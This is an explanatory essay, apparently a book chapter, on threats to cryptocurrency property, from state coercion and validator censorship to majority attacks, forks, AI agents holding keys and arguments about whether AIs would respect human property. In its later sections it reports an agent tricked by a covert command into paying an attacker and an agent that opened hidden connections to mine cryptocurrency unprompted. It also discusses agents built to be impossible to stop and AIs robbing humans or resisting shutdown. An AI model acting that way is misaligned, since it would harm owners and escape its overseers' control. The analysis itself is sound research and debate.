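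Better custody changes this result only if the owner is already out of the government's reach, or if she can't comply and the government believes her. Secrecy can help other owners, because the government can't threaten someone over her bitcoin until it knows she has some. An owner who bought through an exchange has probably lost that advantage, but one who earned her bitcoin privately and never told anyone may still have it.

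## The power of those who run the network

An owner who has kept her key from burglars and officials still needs other people to record her payments. These people, called validators (miners in Bitcoin), run computers that help decide which transactions enter the ledger. They can delay her payment, leave it out or put someone else's ahead of it, and if enough of them work together, they can erase a recent one. They can't spend her coin without her signature, so they have less power than a bank that can move a customer's money by itself.

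### How a delay can cost Ana her property

Suppose miners with 90 per cent of Bitcoin's computing power ignore Ana's payment. The other miners find a block every 100 minutes on average, so she waits about that long instead of the usual ten minutes. But miners with just 51 per cent can keep her payment out of the chain if they also refuse to build on any block that contains it, because their branch will eventually outgrow every branch that includes the payment.

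Many contracts have deadlines, so delaying a transaction can be enough to take someone's property. If Ana's loan contract gives Ben her tokens unless she repays by 1 June, validators who keep her repayment off the blockchain until 2 June give him $150 of tokens for a $100 debt. A bitcoin vault has the same weakness, because a thief's withdrawal goes through if miners exclude the cancelling transaction for 1,008 blocks.

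Changing the order of transactions can also cost her money. Suppose the price of her tokens has just fallen far enough that anyone may pay off her debt and take $105 of tokens for $100. She sends $20 to reduce the debt. A validator who sees her repayment in the queue can put his own purchase first and make $5 at her expense. Traders call this kind of profit maximal extractable value, or MEV.

### Exclusion after the Tornado Cash sanctions

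In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that mix many people's money to hide who paid whom. Companies called builders assemble most of Ethereum's blocks, and services called relays pass them to validators. Several relays promised to leave out transactions involving sanctioned addresses.

*Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that every relay let some sanctioned transactions through, including the relays that had promised to exclude them. When the US Treasury sanctioned new addresses on 8 November 2022, Flashbots, which ran one of the relays, took two days to update its list. A survey from that year, *SoK: MEV Countermeasures*, put the median wait at 14.93 seconds for sanctioned transactions and 8.87 seconds for others. The exclusion delayed a typical user by only about six seconds because the next validator would often accept a refused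 transaction.

Use of Tornado Cash fell sharply after the United States sanctioned it. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) tracked deposits and withdrawals on three ledgers up to June 2025. The pools for large sums emptied first, and activity didn't recover when the United States lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Because the contracts still worked, the study attributes the decline to legal and reputational pressure on users. A mixer hides people less well when fewer of them use it, which may help explain why they didn't come back.

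Exclusion is easier on ledgers where fewer people choose the transactions. On BNB Smart Chain, a ledger linked to the exchange Binance, only approved builders may offer blocks to validators. *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026) reports that these builders routinely drop valid transactions that would reduce their profit. A government could give the same few companies a list of people to exclude. With stablecoins, it can go directly to the issuers. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (2026) counts at least $1.5 billion frozen by issuers.

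Ethereum's developers plan to make exclusion harder with a rule called FOCIL, but the upgrade that would contain it has no date. *EIP-7805*, by Thiery, d'Amato and colleagues, would have a randomly chosen committee of validators publish lists of waiting transactions in each slot, the 12-second interval in which Ethereum adds a block. Other validators would vote only for a block that includes the listed transactions. The *focil-devnet-0 spec*, the plan for a first test network, sets the committee at 16 members and schedules the network's launch for 31 August 2026.

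A rich opponent could still pay to block Ana's transaction. *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (2026) shows that someone who bribes the whole committee and the block's builder in every slot can exclude a transaction indefinitely. Suppose it costs $2 to bribe each of the 16 committee members, including the expense of arranging the bribe, and $50 to bribe the builder. The attacker would then spend $82 a slot, or about $590,000 a day. Ana can raise the attacker's cost by offering a higher fee, because the attacker has to outbid it in every slot while she pays it only once.

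The attack also assumes that everyone takes the money. If one validator in ten refuses on principle, the chance that a committee of 16 includes at least one who refuses is 81 per cent. But lists don't help if most validators obey the party that wants Ana excluded, because those validators can vote for blocks that ignore the lists.

### What it costs to rewrite the ledger

Suppose Mallory buys Ana's tractor with bitcoin. Ana waits an hour for six blocks and hands over the tractor. Meanwhile, Mallory has been secretly mining a branch in which he sends the same coins to himself. When his branch is longer than the public one, he publishes it and the nodes switch to it. Ana has lost both the tractor and the payment.

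Mallory can reverse only payments he signed himself. A coin Ana has held for years is much safer than one she has just received, because it has many more blocks on top of it.

The economist Eric Budish worked out what it costs to deter such an attack. Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, starts from the fact that anyone may become a miner. Let N be the number of machines, c the cost of running one for the time it takes to find a block, and p the reward for a block. If p is more than N × c, mining is profitable and more people join. If it is less, some leave. The number of machines settles where

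N × c = p

An attacker brings A times as many machines as the honest miners have and runs them for the time of t blocks. This costs A × t × N × c, which is the same as A × t × p. If a stands for A × t and V for what the attacker can gain, the attack doesn't pay as long as a × p is greater than V, or

p > V/a

In Budish's main example, sellers wait an hour before they release the goods, and the attacker spends another hour making purchases. The cheapest attack then uses 1.43 times the honest miners' computing power for about 14 blocks, so it costs about 20 times what miners are paid per block. To deter the attack, that payment must be at least 5 per cent of the amount the attacker could steal. For a $1 billion theft, users would have to pay miners $50 million every ten minutes, or $2.6 trillion a year. For a $40 billion theft, they would have to pay as much a year as the world's output for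 2023.

At the summer 2026 price of about $65,000 a coin, the 3.125 new bitcoins in each block were worth about $200,000. By this formula, they deter thefts of up to about $4 million, before counting transaction fees. The number of new coins halves roughly every four years, so the protection will halve too unless the price or fees rise. Sellers can increase the protection by waiting longer before handing over what they sold. If the attacker's purchases and the wait take a week in total, deterring a $1 billion theft costs $47.8 billion a year.

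Budish compares the ledger to a bank that relies entirely on guards. An ordinary bank robber has to get past the guards and then police reinforcements, and still risks prison. One police force can protect many banks because robbers rarely attack them all at once. Bitcoin has no such reinforcements, so it has to pay all its guards all the time. Owners who want to do without loyal police would give up a very cheap form of protection.

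The formula may overstate the attacker's costs, because he collects the block rewards on his own branch. If the coin keeps its price and his machines are as efficient as everyone else's, the rewards cover his costs. Gans and Halaburda (2023), in *“Zero Cost” Majority Attacks on Permissionless Blockchains*, find that the net cost can be negative. They conclude that security has to come partly from people acting outside the ledger's rules.

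Yet nobody has carried out such an attack on Bitcoin. Budish attributes this to miners' use of specialised chips, which are useless for other work and which he estimates are worth about $12.5 billion in total. If an attack destroyed confidence in Bitcoin, the attacker's own chips would lose their value. That risk makes deterrence about 2,500 times cheaper, so a block reward of $20,000 would be enough to deter a $1 billion theft.

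This protection works only if an attack would make the price collapse, which would ruin Ana as well. It also fails against someone who wants a collapse, such as a speculator who bets on the price falling before he attacks. Budish found about $24 billion of open bitcoin futures on the main cryptocurrency exchanges in April 2024.

The network could instead respond by adopting a different mining calculation, which would make both the attacker's and the honest miners' chips useless. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, pointed out in 2016 that this works only once, after which the attacker can attack repeatedly.

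### Deposits that an attacker can lose

Ethereum has used proof of stake since 2022. Validators lock up ether, the ledger's currency, as a deposit and vote in proportion to it. A block becomes final when validators with two-thirds of the stake have signed it. If two conflicting blocks both become final, validators with at least a third of the stake must have signed both, and their signatures identify them. The ledger can then destroy their deposits, a penalty known as slashing.

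Suppose validators have locked up $90 billion. An attacker who finalizes two conflicting histories stands to lose at least $30 billion, while honest validators keep their deposits and the ledger can continue. This penalty is the best reply to Budish's argument, because the attacker loses capital even if the coin's price does not collapse.

Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024), in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, prove that such punishment is impossible against an attacker with half or more of the resources if honest participants may come and go without notice, as Bitcoin's miners do. Suppose two groups with equal resources each build a history, apparently without hearing from the other. One is honest and the other is only pretending to be cut off. Someone who arrives later sees the same evidence against both, so a rule that punishes the liars would punish the honest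 group if the roles were reversed.

Even if all honest validators stay online, an attacker with a third of the stake can sign one history for one group and a conflicting history for another. If messages between the groups can be delayed indefinitely, he can sell his stake before either finds out.

Slashing works when honest validators stay online, messages arrive within a known time limit, and the attacker has less than two-thirds of the stake. The limit can be days or weeks, long enough for people to contact one another by other means, but deposits have to stay locked even longer.

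| Attacker's share of Ethereum's stake | What the attacker can do | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| More than a third | Stop new blocks from becoming final by staying silent | A slow penalty |
| More than half | Also keep chosen payments out of the ledger | No automatic penalty |
| Two-thirds or more | Also make blocks final alone and reverse them later | Nothing, if the attacker withdraws before others can punish him |

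Validators that go silent have to be penalised slowly because they may only have a broken computer. Budish calculates that stopping Ethereum for a day would cost an attacker 0.09 per cent of the honest stake, or $54 million if honest validators have staked $60 billion. Stopping it for two weeks would cost 20.53 per cent, or about $12.3 billion. Against an attacker with two-thirds of the stake, Ethereum's documentation offers only two defences, the enormous cost of buying that much stake and the option for users to agree on a new fork.

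### Changing the rules instead of forging a signature

The people who run a ledger can also agree to move a coin without its owner's signature. Ethereum's users did this in 2016 to recover money stolen from the DAO, an investment fund. The thief had made the fund's withdrawal function call itself before it finished, and so collected the same ether many times (Buterin, *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability*, 2016). *Hard Forks* (2016), a post on the investor's blog AVC, put the theft at roughly $40 million.

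The fund's rules delayed the thief's withdrawal by several weeks, which gave Ethereum's users time to argue. Five days before the fork, Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork* that neither the Ethereum Foundation nor any other single body could decide whether to fork. But according to Fortune (2016), Ethereum's developers lobbied for it, and some users objected to conflicts of interest.

On 20 July new software moved about 12 million ether to a recovery contract without a signature from whoever controlled the funds. These included money that friendly hackers had already rescued. Buterin reported in *Hard Fork Completed* (2016) that roughly 85 per cent of miners were on the new branch. Six days later, in *Onward from the Hard Fork* (2016), he committed the Foundation to that branch, citing a vote of coin holders and the choices of application developers.

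The rest kept the old ledger going, with the thief's coins still on it. The Ethereum Classic declaration of independence promised a blockchain free of censorship and outside interference. Most applications and customers went with the new branch. By 2025 the total value of the coins on the old branch was only around 1 per cent of the total on the new one.

Validators on Sui, a newer proof-of-stake ledger, acted much faster. On 22 May 2025 a thief took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs on Sui. He moved roughly $61 million to Ethereum before Sui's validators began refusing his transactions, according to CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack*. This froze the remaining $162 million on Sui, but the validators had no power over the coins on Ethereum.

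Validators then voted on whether to take the frozen coins. Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* describes a rule change that let a chosen address act as the thief's two addresses, for one named transaction each, "without a signature from the hackers". Validators with 90.9 per cent of the stake, excluding the Foundation's, voted yes. The vote ended on 29 May, a week after the theft, as Jakobson reports in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*. The coins went to a wallet that needed four of six keys. Cetus, the Foundation and an auditing firm each held two.

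Both changes helped victims of theft. But validators who can take a thief's coins in a week can take Ana's just as quickly if enough of them agree, or if someone can order them all to do it.

### How few people that might take

Most Bitcoin miners work through pools, which combine many owners' machines, share out the rewards and usually choose which transactions go into a block. In 2025 the two largest pools, Foundry USA and AntPool, together often found around half of all blocks. Miners can switch pools in minutes, which limits how far a pool can abuse its position. In June 2014 a pool called GHash.IO briefly reached about half of Bitcoin's mining power, and enough miners left to bring its share back down. But miners may not notice if their pool leaves out one person's payments, and they lose almost no income when it does.

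Lido, which pools deposits from many people, is the largest staking provider on Ethereum. ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes 'Adversarial Interoperability' Strategy to Combat Monopolies* gives its share as 24 per cent of all staked ether. The exchange Coinbase put its own share at about 11 per cent in 2025. Together they would have more than the third needed to stop blocks from becoming final. Coinbase is a single company that has to obey American courts, but Lido divides its stake among many independent operators, so its share overstates how much stake one court order could control.

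Hosting companies are another weak point. In 2025 roughly a third of Ethereum's nodes ran on Amazon's servers. When the German host Hetzner shut out validators of the Solana ledger in November 2022, more than a fifth of Solana's stake went offline at once. Solana kept running because less than a third of its stake was offline.

China's mining ban is the largest test so far of what a state can do to the machines that run a network. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that China had about three-quarters of Bitcoin's mining power in September 2019 and a little under half by spring 2021, when the government began to close the mines. The network's total mining power fell by about half within two months.

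Bitcoin slowed down but didn't stop. Its software adjusts the difficulty of mining every 2,016 blocks, and on 3 July 2021 it cut the difficulty by 28 per cent because blocks had been taking almost 14 minutes on average. By the end of the year the lost mining power was back. Many miners had moved their machines to the United States, Kazakhstan and elsewhere, and some in China had carried on secretly.

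This recovery is good evidence that Bitcoin can survive a government switching machines off, but much weaker evidence that it can survive a government seizing them and keeping them running. In 2019 China could have taken a majority of the network by seizing machines, without buying any chips. The recovery also depended on other countries having spare electricity and governments that would let the miners in.

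### When a few owners have most of the hardware and energy

If a small group of AI companies or states came to own most of the world's chips, factories and power stations, it could make specialised mining chips to attack Bitcoin. Its AI chips would be almost no use for this. Budish estimates that all the computers of Amazon's cloud business would add only about 0.05 per cent to Bitcoin's mining power, because mining chips do the one calculation required at least 10,000 times more efficiently. Matching the existing stock of mining chips would cost about $12.5 billion by his estimate, a small sum for such a group. Bitcoin uses between 0.3 and 0.8 per cent of the world's electricity, so the group could also supply the electricity.

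Proof of stake resists industrial capacity better, because no factory can make ether. The group would have to buy it from existing owners, which would drive up the price. If the group includes governments, it could more cheaply give orders to the exchanges and staking companies that hold other people's ether.

Budish's condition compares the cost of an attack with the gain, so it gives little protection against an attacker that doesn't care about profit. A government, for example, might only want to stop its opponents from paying anyone. Matching the computing power of all the honest miners would cost it roughly one block reward every ten minutes, or about $10.5 billion a year at $200,000 a block. It would get much of that back in new coins as long as bitcoin kept its price. A price collapse would reduce that income, but it would also achieve the goal of a government that wanted to get rid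 of Bitcoin.

A group that controls the internet and electricity can split a ledger without a majority of the mining power. Suppose a country with a fifth of Bitcoin's mining power cuts its links to the outside for a week. Miners inside find about 200 blocks and miners outside find about 800. When the links return, the nodes inside switch to the longer outside branch and discard the blocks mined inside the country that week. If Ana sold her car there during that week, she may lose the payment because the buyer had spent the same coins abroad.

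Ethereum's penalty for silent validators makes a long network cut worse. Each side counts the other's validators as silent and slowly reduces their deposits. After some weeks, each side can hold two-thirds of the stake remaining on its own branch, and the two sides then finalize conflicting histories without any validator having cheated. Budish and colleagues' condition on delivery times rules this case out, but a government that controls the cables can violate it.

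A payment takes only a few hundred bytes, so Ana could send one by satellite or short-wave radio if the internet failed. She would still need a seller who could receive confirmation of the payment.

The group might also leave the old ledger alone and start a rival. It could copy every balance except those of 10,000 political opponents, and announce that it will sell electricity, food and computing power only for coins on the new ledger. Other people would move to the new ledger to buy these things, and the opponents would be left with coins that hardly anyone wanted.

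### Leaving a captured ledger

Users can use the same technique against validators who capture the network. If validators start to exclude people, the other users can fork the ledger and continue without those validators. On a proof-of-stake ledger, the new branch can delete those validators' deposits.

The threat of leaving gives honest users some power over validators, because validators earn a coin that would be worth much less if those users left. This threat worked against GHash.IO without a fork.

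But nobody has to trade on a fork. If Ana's coins were worth $20,000 and sellers who handle only 5 per cent of the trade accept the new branch, hers might fetch around $1,000 there. Captors can also discourage people from leaving by targeting only a few owners. If they freeze the coins of 1 per cent of owners, the other 99 per cent can still use theirs on the captured ledger, where the shops and exchanges are. Those owners have little reason to accept Ana's coins from the new branch unless they think they could be next.

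Companies that redeem tokens strongly influence which branch of a split blockchain survives. Before Ethereum switched to proof of stake in 2022, the issuers of USDC and USDT announced that they would support only the new system. Any branch that kept the old system would have listed billions of dollars in tokens that nobody would redeem.

A branch with few miners is also easy to attack. Ethereum Classic later suffered attacks that rewrote between 140 and 7,000 blocks, and thieves rewrote up to 22 blocks of Bitcoin Gold, a small offshoot of Bitcoin. If the captors have most of the machines that suit the old mining calculation, those who leave have to choose a new calculation and find hardware for it.

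People can therefore fork away from a captured ledger only if somebody outside the captors' control still has chips, electricity and goods to sell. Buterin discusses this wider problem in his December 2025 essay *Balance of Power*. According to ForkLog's summary, he argues that people want what governments, companies and mass movements can achieve, but fear what any of them might do with too much power. Clumsiness used to limit large organisations as they grew, and so did the leak of their ideas to competitors through departing staff, trade and imitation. Buterin thinks automation has reduced the clumsiness and proprietary technology has reduced the leaks.

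His remedy is to spread control of technology deliberately. Governments can require common standards, as the European Union did with the USB-C charging socket, and ban contracts that stop staff from joining a rival. Programmers can publish code under licences that oblige anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source. Developers can also build products that work with a dominant platform without its permission, such as an alternative app for a social network. Users can then leave the platform's interface without losing touch with the people who stay, which addresses the weakness of a fork.

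Buterin also wants every serious project to plan how it will prevent power from concentrating within it, just as it plans how to earn money. He considers Lido a good example because it has many operators. But Péter Szilágyi, a developer of Ethereum's most widely used software, complained in October 2025 that Buterin's own opinion determines the rules of Ethereum itself.

Several of these measures need a government willing to pass them and able to enforce them on large companies. They could help owners a great deal while power is still fairly widely spread. But once a few owners have most of the chips and energy and can also direct the enforcers, a law requiring them to share would work only if they consented, and software that connects to their platforms would still need their electricity.

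## What changes when AI systems hold the keys

Once AI systems can shop, trade and negotiate better than their owners, few owners will want to sign every payment themselves. An AI agent can sign for its owner only if the ledger accepts its signatures, so somebody has to give it a key.

### Lending a key to an agent

Ana could copy her private key into her agent's software, but the agent could then spend everything she has. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes two agents that lost large sums. Lobstar Wilde sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip, and AIxbt sent $100,000 in ether to an attacker who had covertly sent it a command. The nodes accepted both payments because the signatures were valid.

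Ana can limit the damage by keeping her money in a smart contract with two keys. Her own key can do anything, and she keeps it on a device the agent can't reach. She writes limits on the agent's key into the contract: it can spend at most 50 USDC a day, it can pay only the shops and services on a list, and it stops working after 30 days. When the agent sends a payment, the contract adds it to the day's total and checks the recipient and the date. If any check fails, it rejects the payment, just as USDT's contract rejects payments from a blacklisted address. As long as the contract has no bugs, the agent can't lose more than $1,500, and Ana can cancel its key early with her own.

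Bitcoin's scripts can't keep a running total of the agent's spending, so a co-signer has to apply the spending limit. Ana might use a 2-of-3 script with one key for the agent, one for a security company and one for herself. The company signs the agent's small payments automatically and asks Ana about large ones. If the agent misbehaves, she and the company can move the coin without it.

Asking Ana works only if the agent rarely asks. If it sends her 200 requests a day and she spends 15 seconds on each, checking them takes 50 minutes, and she will probably start approving them unread. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) expects human oversight to become physically impossible once there are millions of agents. A second AI system could check the requests instead. If a trick fools each system 5 per cent of the time and they fail independently, it fools both 0.25 per cent of the time. But the three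 models that Kota tested as oracles often failed on the same questions, so two similar models might be little safer than one.

Limits also control where the money goes better than how well the agent uses it. Suppose Ana lets her agent trade her $20,000 on an exchange but not withdraw it. An attacker tricks the agent into trading with him at prices 1 per cent worse than the market. After 100 trades, each using her whole balance, she has about 37 per cent of her money left (0.99^100), although the agent never withdrew anything.

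### The agent in the enforcer's place

Within its limits, the agent now does what police officers and bank clerks did in the older system. Ana's claim holds only if the agent carries out her wishes and refuses other people's. An agent that refuses nobody will obey an attacker, and one with its own aims may spend her money pursuing them. Marino and Juels mention an agent that researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba were developing, which opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being told to.

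The company that makes an agent can also change how the agent behaves. By the earlier estimate, forcing 100,000 owners to hand over their keys one at a time might cost a government $4 billion. If those owners have all given full control of their coins to the same company's agents, the government need only give that company an order, and one software update could make every agent sign. At $20,000 an owner, the update would collect $2 billion at almost no cost. Agents limited to $50 a day could give away only $5 million on the first day, and owners who noticed could then cancel the agents' keys.

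Ana therefore keeps much of her protection if she sets tight limits and holds the master key herself. But tight limits can cost her money, because an agent that has to wait for her approval will miss trades that a freer agent makes. She will be tempted to raise the limit a little each year. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose control more generally through small handovers like these. An owner who has delegated everything for twenty years may still have her master key but no longer understand her finances well enough to know when to use it.

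### Keys that no person has

In the arrangements so far, Ana can take her money back from the agent, but some developers are building agents whose money nobody else can take. Xu points out that an AI agent can't open a bank account because it has no legal identity, but that any program can generate a key pair and receive coins. Ledgers also suit the tiny payments agents make, since a card company's minimum fee of about $0.30 is 300 times the price of a $0.001 query to an AI model. An agent with sole control of its money can have what Hodgson would call possession without property. Its legal owner, if it has one, may have title to the agent but no control of its money.

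Suppose Ben loads an agent's program into trusted hardware, where the program generates a private key and publishes only the public key. Remote attestation shows which program has the private key, so anyone can inspect that program to check that it has no command for revealing the key or sending Ben the agent's money. When the agent pays for something, the program signs the payment inside the chip. It also saves an encrypted copy of the key that only the same program can unlock, so the agent can restart after a power cut.

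Ben can still unplug his machine. If it holds the only copy of the key, the agent's coins are then stuck. A sturdier design keeps copies in trusted hardware belonging to several operators, so that no single operator can stop the agent.

Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, call such an agent sovereign. They argue that responsibility for it is spread among the model's provider, the chip's maker, the computing network and token holders, none of whom can see inside the agent or stop it. This overstates the agent's independence. If the agent buys its decisions from an outside AI model, the model's provider can influence every payment without seeing the key. A physical attack on the trusted hardware could also expose the key.

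### What such agents have done so far

Spore.fun, launched in 2024, runs agents that have their own wallets and social-media accounts. According to Hu and Fangting, the agents issue tokens to pay their running costs and create successors. Some lines of agents survived and others died out. Some exploited quirks of the platforms they used, and descendants came to behave differently from one another.

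An agent of this kind runs as long as it can pay for computing. If it has $100, earns $8 a day and spends $10, it will stop after 50 days. But anyone can restart it years later by sending it money.

Even if nobody can extract an agent's key, someone might replace the AI that runs the agent. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, built a small neural network whose 416 weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are calculated from the agent's private key. Before accepting each step, the Solana ledger checks that the weights still match the key, using a proof that doesn't reveal the key. The agent ran for 2.36 days on a Solana test network, with two interruptions that the operator had to fix, and the ledger rejected a substitute network. Suzuki concedes that whoever runs the host computer can still halt or seize the agent. The method is also far from useful AI, because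 its weights are in effect random numbers that never change, whereas a capable model gets its weights from training.

### Ownerless agents and the harm they could do

When Ben dies, nothing on the ledger changes, and his agent may go on trading. If he was the only person who could correct it, nobody will notice when its behaviour drifts from what he wanted. Hu and Fangting compare such agents to feral animals, which keep the abilities people bred into them but no longer have an owner responsible for them.

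To see whether a rule could prevent this, they wrote a fictional Ethereum standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and an heir. They then tried to defeat it, with language models helping to play both sides. A thief bribes the people who certify deaths and inherits the agents of a woman who is still alive. The designers add more witnesses and waiting periods, which gradually rebuild the courts and registries that the ledger was meant to avoid. In the last round, an agent buys false identity papers, hires people to pass the biometric checks and names a human it invented as heir. The exercise identifies the main difficulty with a law that only humans may own coins, which is that somebody has to certify who is human and can then also exclude humans. As a design exercise, it gives no evidence of how often any of this would happen.

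Marino and Juels describe a more immediate danger, in which someone tells an agent to increase its holdings however it sees fit and the agent launches a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme. Nobody can switch off the contract or reverse the payments, and investigators may not be able to find out who deployed the agent. They call the new sources of harm autonomy, anonymity and automaticity. They also think access to cryptocurrency should count as a dangerous capability, partly because an agent could spend coins on computing power to run copies of itself.

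They accept that exchanges can stop some payments and that stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, but think a capable agent could learn to avoid both. They suggest that developers test agents for blockchain skills before release, and that researchers study kill switches for the contracts agents deploy. But a kill switch, like a pause key, could also stop a legitimate contract.

### Protection for AI wealth

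A node can check that a signature is valid, but not whether a person or a program made it. The rules that protect Ana's coin from a government with robot police therefore also protect an AI agent's coin from an elected government. A court could order the agent to pay taxes or compensate its victims, but the court would have no bank to send the order to. It would have to target what the agent needs to run, such as hosting, chips and electricity.

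Strong protection of everyone's property could still leave people owning a shrinking share of total wealth. Suppose people own 99 per cent of all wealth and AI agents own 1 per cent. If the agents' wealth grows by 20 per cent a year and people's by 5 per cent, the agents will own about half after 34 years. After 50 years, people will be more than eleven times as rich as they were at the start but will own only 11 per cent of the total.

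People might avoid this by having their own AI systems copy the agents' investments, as the strategy-stealing assumption suggests. But people also have to live on part of their returns. If both sides earn 10 per cent a year and people spend 4 percentage points of it while the agents reinvest everything, the agents still catch up after about 124 years. In both examples, nobody steals any coins and every human key keeps working.

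The calculation assumes that agents own their earnings. If their wallets ultimately belong to people, as most do now, the growth goes to those people instead. Each agent whose earnings nobody else can take moves some wealth out of human control, and a human government will find that hard to reverse.

### Why AIs might respect property

A cryptographic key won't protect people's property if AI systems or their owners control the police, the chips and the power stations. Whoever has that much power can take over the network, start a rival ledger or force people to sign transfers. People would then keep what they own only if the stronger side had a reason to leave it alone.

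Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs could have reason to respect property even if they aren't kind. He begins with Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states have enough votes to amend the constitution and take it, and enough soldiers to win the war that might follow. In his view, they leave it alone mainly because every other owner in America would fear being next. People who expect to lose their property also stop working and investing, so there would be less for anyone to buy.

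Assadi thinks the same logic would apply to AIs if they could earn wages and own property. An AI that helped rob humans would show every other AI that the strong may rob the weak, and many AIs would be weaker than some other AI. He calls secure property a focal point, meaning an arrangement that everyone follows because they expect everyone else to. This arrangement can work even if AIs have strange aims. An AI that wants only paperclips might get more of them by earning money and buying them than by attempting a risky revolution.

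His historical evidence is Soviet Russia, which confiscated most land and factories after 1917. He told the interviewer Daniel Filan that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Russia was fighting a civil war at the time, so these figures exaggerate the effect of confiscation alone. The Bolsheviks also confiscated from the people who did the work, and confiscating from humans who produce nothing might not have the same effect.

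The objection Filan presses hardest in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* is that AIs could agree to rob only owners who no longer do anything useful, so useful AIs would have nothing to fear. Assadi answers that a useful AI may later become obsolete. If it had savings, it would then be in the same position as the humans, so it should oppose a rule that lets others take property from anyone who has stopped working. Filan replies that engineers may be able to upgrade an old AI far more easily than a person, so the AI might not expect to become obsolete.

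A simple calculation shows how strong the fear would have to be. Let h be the share of all wealth that humans own, so AIs own 1 − h. If the AIs take everything, they lose a fraction x of the total through fighting, lower investment and later thefts from one another. They are left with 1 − x, so the theft pays when

1 − x > 1 − h, or x < h

When people own 99 per cent of everything, only a loss of more than 99 per cent of the total would deter AIs from taking it. When people own 11 per cent, a loss of 12 per cent is enough. The danger would therefore be greatest if AIs could take human property while humans still owned most of it. This calculation assumes that the AIs could agree on how to divide the proceeds, which might be the hardest part.

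Self-enforcing ownership may also weaken Assadi's argument. An AI whose savings depend on courts and custom has reason to defend both. If a key protects its coins whatever happens to human owners, the AI has less to lose when respect for property collapses. It could still lose its chips and electricity, which no key can fully protect.

### When the convention would fail

Assadi considers how the existing convention might be replaced if one AI became stronger than everyone else combined. It would have nobody to fear and no reason to respect anyone's property. He thinks this would require AI research to speed itself up without more chips or outside data. He puts the chance at 5 to 10 per cent, a personal judgement based on data he calls extremely noisy. He works for Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories, so he has an interest in making rapid AI development look safer.

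AIs might instead coordinate so well that they could rob humans together without fearing one another. They could try to build an AI to enforce their agreement, but Assadi points out that one side might hide a flaw in it. He adds that superior organisation doesn't usually lead to robbery, since Amazon doesn't rob a man selling ice cream on the beach. But the state would punish Amazon if it did.

AIs could also agree to respect one another's property but not humans'. Assadi doubts that they would do this if they had worked with people in the same companies for years. He thinks AIs without rights would be more likely to unite against humans, as slaves have sometimes turned on all free people.

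He accepts that history has at least one bad precedent. Europeans who reached Tasmania around 1800 met a population with far simpler technology and no authorities to negotiate with, and they killed many Tasmanians and took everything. He concludes that human property is safer if different kinds of AI join the economy gradually. It is in most danger if a separate and very powerful society of AIs appears suddenly, so his case for AI rights is weakest in the scenario where people would most need it to work.

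### Trade as a reason for peace

Assadi's argument works even if AIs want nothing from people, whereas the argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) relies on humans and AIs having something to sell each other. Salib and Goldstein model humans and AIs as two players, each of which can attack or ignore the other. Humans attack by shutting the AIs down, retraining them or controlling them completely, and AIs attack by permanently preventing humans from pursuing their aims.

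| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans ignore AIs | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Attacking gets you 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side ignores you, and fighting back gets you 1,000 instead of nothing if it attacks. Both sides therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although peace would have given each of them 3,000. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it depends only on the order of the numbers, not their exact values.

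Salib and Goldstein argue that a legal right not to be shut down wouldn't secure peace between humans and AIs, because humans couldn't credibly promise to honour it as AIs became more capable. They propose giving AIs rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A promise of peace would still be unenforceable, because after a successful attack there would be nobody left to sue. But the two sides could make billions of small trades, each worth making, and whoever attacked would lose all the later ones.

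Suppose future trade is worth 2,100 to each side, a figure chosen only for illustration. Peace now pays 5,100, which is more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. But fighting back is still the best response to an attack, so each side has to consider how likely the other is to stay peaceful. If that chance is p, peace is the better choice when

5,100p > 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

which requires p to be above 91 per cent. If trade is worth 7,000, peace pays 10,000 and is the better choice whenever p is above 17 per cent. A little trade hardly helps, but a lot of it makes peace much safer.

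People need something to sell for this to work. Salib and Goldstein expect human labour to keep some value even if AIs become better at every task, because an AI's time could be worth more on other tasks. But human labour keeps a high value only while AI labour is scarce. Suppose an AI earns $1,000 an hour from research, and a repair would take it one hour or a person ten. The AI gains by paying the person anything up to $1,000, or $100 an hour. If chips become so plentiful that another hour of AI work costs $2, nobody will pay the person more than 20 cents an hour.

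We can also learn little from the model about owners like Ana, because it represents humanity as a single player. A few people and their AI systems might keep trading peacefully with each other while they take everyone else's property.

A related argument is that the first very capable AIs would need factories, power stations and chips, nearly all of which people already own, as well as customers. As long as taxes and regulation weren't too heavy, an AI that leased a car factory and paid its taxes would grow faster than one that broke the law and built its own economy in a desert. Law-abiding AIs might come to support people much as workers support pensioners they have never met, because obeying the law would be easier than leaving or fighting it.

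Governments have reason to protect pensioners because pensioners can vote and workers hope to become pensioners. If AIs did nearly all the work and paid nearly all the tax, a government would have more reason to please them than to protect people who contributed nothing. AIs would also need human factories less as they built their own. People could use their early advantage to set up institutions that suit both humans and AIs, but those institutions might not last.

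### Owning galaxies

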